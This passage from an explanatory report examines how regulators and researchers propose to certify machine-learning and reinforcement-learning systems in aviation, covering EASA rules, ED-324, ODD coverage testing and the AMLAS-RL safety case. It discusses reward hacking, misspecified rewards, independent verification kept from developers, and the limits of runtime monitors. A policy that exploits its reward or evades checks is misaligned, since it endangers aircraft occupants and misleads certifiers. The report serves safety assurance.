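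Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that the proposed rules apply to supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data. EASA plans to extend them in stages to more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

Regulators also have a technical reason to treat reinforcement learning separately. Learning assurance examines a data set, but in reinforcement learning the policy's own actions determine which situations it encounters in training, so changing the reward can change the training data too. Good coverage also does not show that the reward is right. An auditor could confirm that a dogfight simulator was accurate and that training had covered every starting position without noticing that the reward had no penalty for flying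 too close to the other aircraft.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (software that reasons from stated facts and rules) and Level 3 systems. The announcement sets out no requirements for reward functions, training environments or the gap between simulators and reality. mefby's blog summary of the foreword and introduction also mentions no requirements for reward design, but it reports that developers must show that their scenarios, as well as their data, are correct, complete and representative.

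For Level 3, mefby describes oversight either by a remote person, who can step in when the system raises an alert, or by an independent system that does the job of a watchful human. The second option resembles runtime assurance and, like the filters for fighter aircraft, would not correct a flawed reward function.

The draft also proposes credit for a "net safety benefit". If a system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the level of assurance it requires by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This could get useful safety systems into service sooner. But EASA should not accept weak evidence about a particular condition, such as Waymo's closed freeway lanes, because a system is safer overall.

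### The industry standard and the American approach

Regulators often accept an industry standard as a way of meeting their rules. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee's main standard for machine learning is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. At the time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development that month.

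As of early December 2026, the standard is still a draft, with a target date of 31 December, according to EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning has a target date of 30 June 2027. Because that report is a gap analysis, agreed methods for reward-trained systems will probably take longer.

The FAA has relied more on individual projects. When an aircraft has a novel feature that existing rules do not cover, the FAA can set special conditions for that design. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance recommends gaining experience step by step, starting with lower-risk uses. The roadmap also distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use.

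The agency has also supported research on particular systems, such as the runway alignment design that Paul and colleagues studied. A broader American research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), evaluates current methods for verifying learned software. It finds great potential in uses such as collision avoidance, but uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. The report came out in June 2026, but the research for it ended in September 2024, before EASA proposed its rules.

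The two approaches differ less in practice than in principle, because EASA also works case by case for now. It can apply parts of Issue 2 to a particular aircraft through a document called a Certification Review Item. The European approach gives manufacturers earlier notice of the evidence they will need, while the American one lets the regulator learn from real designs before it writes general rules. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agencies have also agreed to regular leadership reviews of approval routes and flight-deck automation.

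### Counting the combinations

Covering the whole ODD quickly becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. Ten parameters with five ranges each give 5^10, or about 9.8 million, combinations. If each combination needs one minute of simulation, one computer would take 18.6 years to test them all once, and 1,000 computers would take about a week. With five more parameters, also with five ranges each, there would be 30.5 billion combinations, and the same 1,000 computers would need 58 years.

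One test per combination is also a very weak standard. Showing a failure rate below 1% for each combination would take 300 tests, or 2.9 billion tests in total for the original ten parameters.

Checking each parameter separately requires far fewer tests, since five can cover all 50 ranges, but it misses failures that depend on a combination of parameters. For example, a test set of clear mornings and cloudy afternoons would include clear skies and afternoons, but not the clear-afternoon shadow that caused TaxiNet to fail.

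EASA and Collins Aerospace had earlier suggested dividing the ODD into regions and checking that each contains enough examples. According to Stefani and colleagues, the two organizations used only two broad categories (mission pattern and operating environment), judged the result by eye, and did not say how small the regions should be.

Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose a more systematic method. Engineers first merge related parameters where they can, such as the type and intensity of rain. They then work out how the parameters depend on one another, remove combinations that are impossible or harmless, and divide the rest into small ranges. Every remaining combination must contain at least one test. A program lists the combinations that have none, and engineers turn them into new test scenarios.

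The researchers tried the method on VerticalCAS, a simplified relative of ACAS X that issues vertical instructions. Five quantities define its ODD: the difference in altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the time until they are closest, and the previous instruction.

| Stage | Combinations |
|---|---|
| All five quantities | 55,296,000 |
| After fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignoring the previous instruction | 192,000 |
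| After removing situations judged harmless | 76,416 |
| Covered by existing simulations | 2,001 (2.6%) |

Some of the removals follow from simple physics. The other aircraft flies level, and the aircraft with VerticalCAS can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. A near-collision requires a vertical gap below 100 feet. With t seconds left, the largest starting gap that could still lead to one is therefore

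100 + 53.3t feet

At 10 seconds, the limit is 633 feet, so the method discards larger gaps. After about 26 seconds, the limit exceeds the operational design domain's maximum of 1,500 feet, so the method discards nothing.

The existing simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data, but those rows covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 relevant combinations. A large data set can evidently leave most of an ODD untested. If engineers chose combinations at random, they would need about 900,000 draws on average to hit every one at least once. With a list of the gaps, they need at most 74,415 new scenarios.

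However, most of the reduction came from narrowing the problem. Fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignoring the previous instruction removed 99.7% of the combinations before the physical limits removed any. Stefani and colleagues made these choices to keep the demonstration small, but a real system must handle aircraft that climb and descend, as in Jeannin and colleagues' example of bad ACAS X advice. The previous instruction matters too, because it helps prevent repeated reversals.

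Removing seemingly "harmless" situations from the tests is also risky. The method discards cases in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. But a faulty network's advice could send the pilot back towards the other aircraft, as happened with a drone when Bak and Tran tested such networks. The tests should therefore include situations that are safe until the network acts.

For larger ODDs, Stefani and colleagues suggest also leaving out very unlikely combinations, if the regulator agrees. This would concentrate tests on realistic conditions, but the developer would need good evidence about which combinations are unlikely. They acknowledge that the network may still behave badly under a combination that the tests cover. They have not yet demonstrated the method on a large ODD.

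### Conditions that matter to the network

A more basic objection is that people choose the parameters, and a network may respond to something they left out. For example, tests that fully covered weather, time of day and starting position could still have missed the skid marks that caused TaxiNet to fail.

The problem can arise even when the ODD consists of the network's own inputs. An engineer might put directions of −180 and +180 degrees in one range, since both mean "directly behind". Testing one would then count as covering both, and could miss the jump in advice that Bak and Tran found between them.

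Stefani and colleagues accept that their method does not measure coverage of a network's internal representation, the numbers the network calculates from an input. Very different conditions can produce similar internal values, and similar conditions can produce very different ones. They argue that coverage of operating conditions and coverage of the internal representation complement each other. A regulator still needs to know whether a system has faced night, rain and crosswinds, however the network represents them.

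That is a good reason to keep the list, but it is difficult to measure internal coverage as well. Valentin and colleagues' landing network describes each patch of an image with 384 numbers. Even if engineers split each number's possible values into only two ranges, the count of possible combinations would have 116 digits. Grouping the values into recurring patterns reduces the count, but in that study the network's reliance on sensible patterns did not predict its accuracy.

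Developers can also add conditions to the list as they find failures, and use runtime monitors to catch some inputs that the list doesn't cover. Both help, but the monitors for landing images missed many errors, and a condition added after a failure comes too late for the aircraft where the failure occurred. The objection seems manageable for networks with a few measured inputs, because engineers can examine those inputs directly, but it remains a serious gap in the argument for approving networks that use cameras.

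### A safety argument for reward-trained policies

In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) propose AMLAS-RL, which adapts an existing assurance method for supervised learning to policies trained on rewards. The developer builds a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The process has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

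The data stage changes most. The developer writes plans for training and internal testing instead of collecting a fixed data set, and applies the usual data standards to the simulator. The simulator must have accurate physics, cover the operating environment, and produce sensor readings that resemble those of the real system. The policy must also encounter the different situations often enough during training. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers so that they cannot tune the policy to pass verification.

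The developer records the reward function in a log during training. If the policy exploits the reward, the team can return to an earlier stage and check whether the safety requirements were too vague. Verification has to use measures other than the reward, including scenarios designed to expose reward hacking. After deployment, the team records whole sequences of events, because abnormal behaviour may not show in a single action.

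Imrie and colleagues demonstrated the process with a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal, limit its time in eight unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. The reward gave points for getting closer to the goal. It was meant to deduct 0.1 points for each timestep in an unsafe zone and 10 points for a collision, the same deduction as for 100 timesteps in a zone.

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' tests | Independent tests, random starts | Independent tests, starts near the obstacle |
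|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | No more than 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy passed the general tests but missed two of the three requirements when the vehicle started near the obstacle. A simplified mathematical model, built from 5,000 further trials, also indicated that the vehicle met all three, because both the tests and the model averaged over random starts. Under AMLAS-RL, the team would now revise its training and test plans. The result is useful because the developers' own tests had not revealed the problem.

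The results are less conclusive than they appear in the table. The independent team ran only 250 trials near the obstacle, so the true success rate there could be from about 51% to 64%. The developers' 60.2%, from 1,000 trials, is also compatible with a true rate below 60%. The requirement limits unsafe time on every mission, but the test results give only an average. If half the missions spent no time in the zones and half spent 31 timesteps there, the average would be 15.5, yet half the missions would break the rule. The reward has a similar weakness, because it deducts the same amount for the twenty-first timestep as for the first.

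The published formulas also appear to contain errors. As printed, the reward subtracts a negative cost, which would give the vehicle 10 points for hitting the obstacle. The formal requirements for reaching the goal and for collisions have the goal and collision states swapped. The low collision rates suggest that the program used the intended formulas. But an auditor who relied on the printed reward would have approved a formula that rewards collisions, so the log should include the code that ran.

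Imrie and colleagues assumed that the simulator represented the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, so their demonstration did not test the gap between simulation and reality. They plan to repeat the task with a physical robot that first learns in a simulator.
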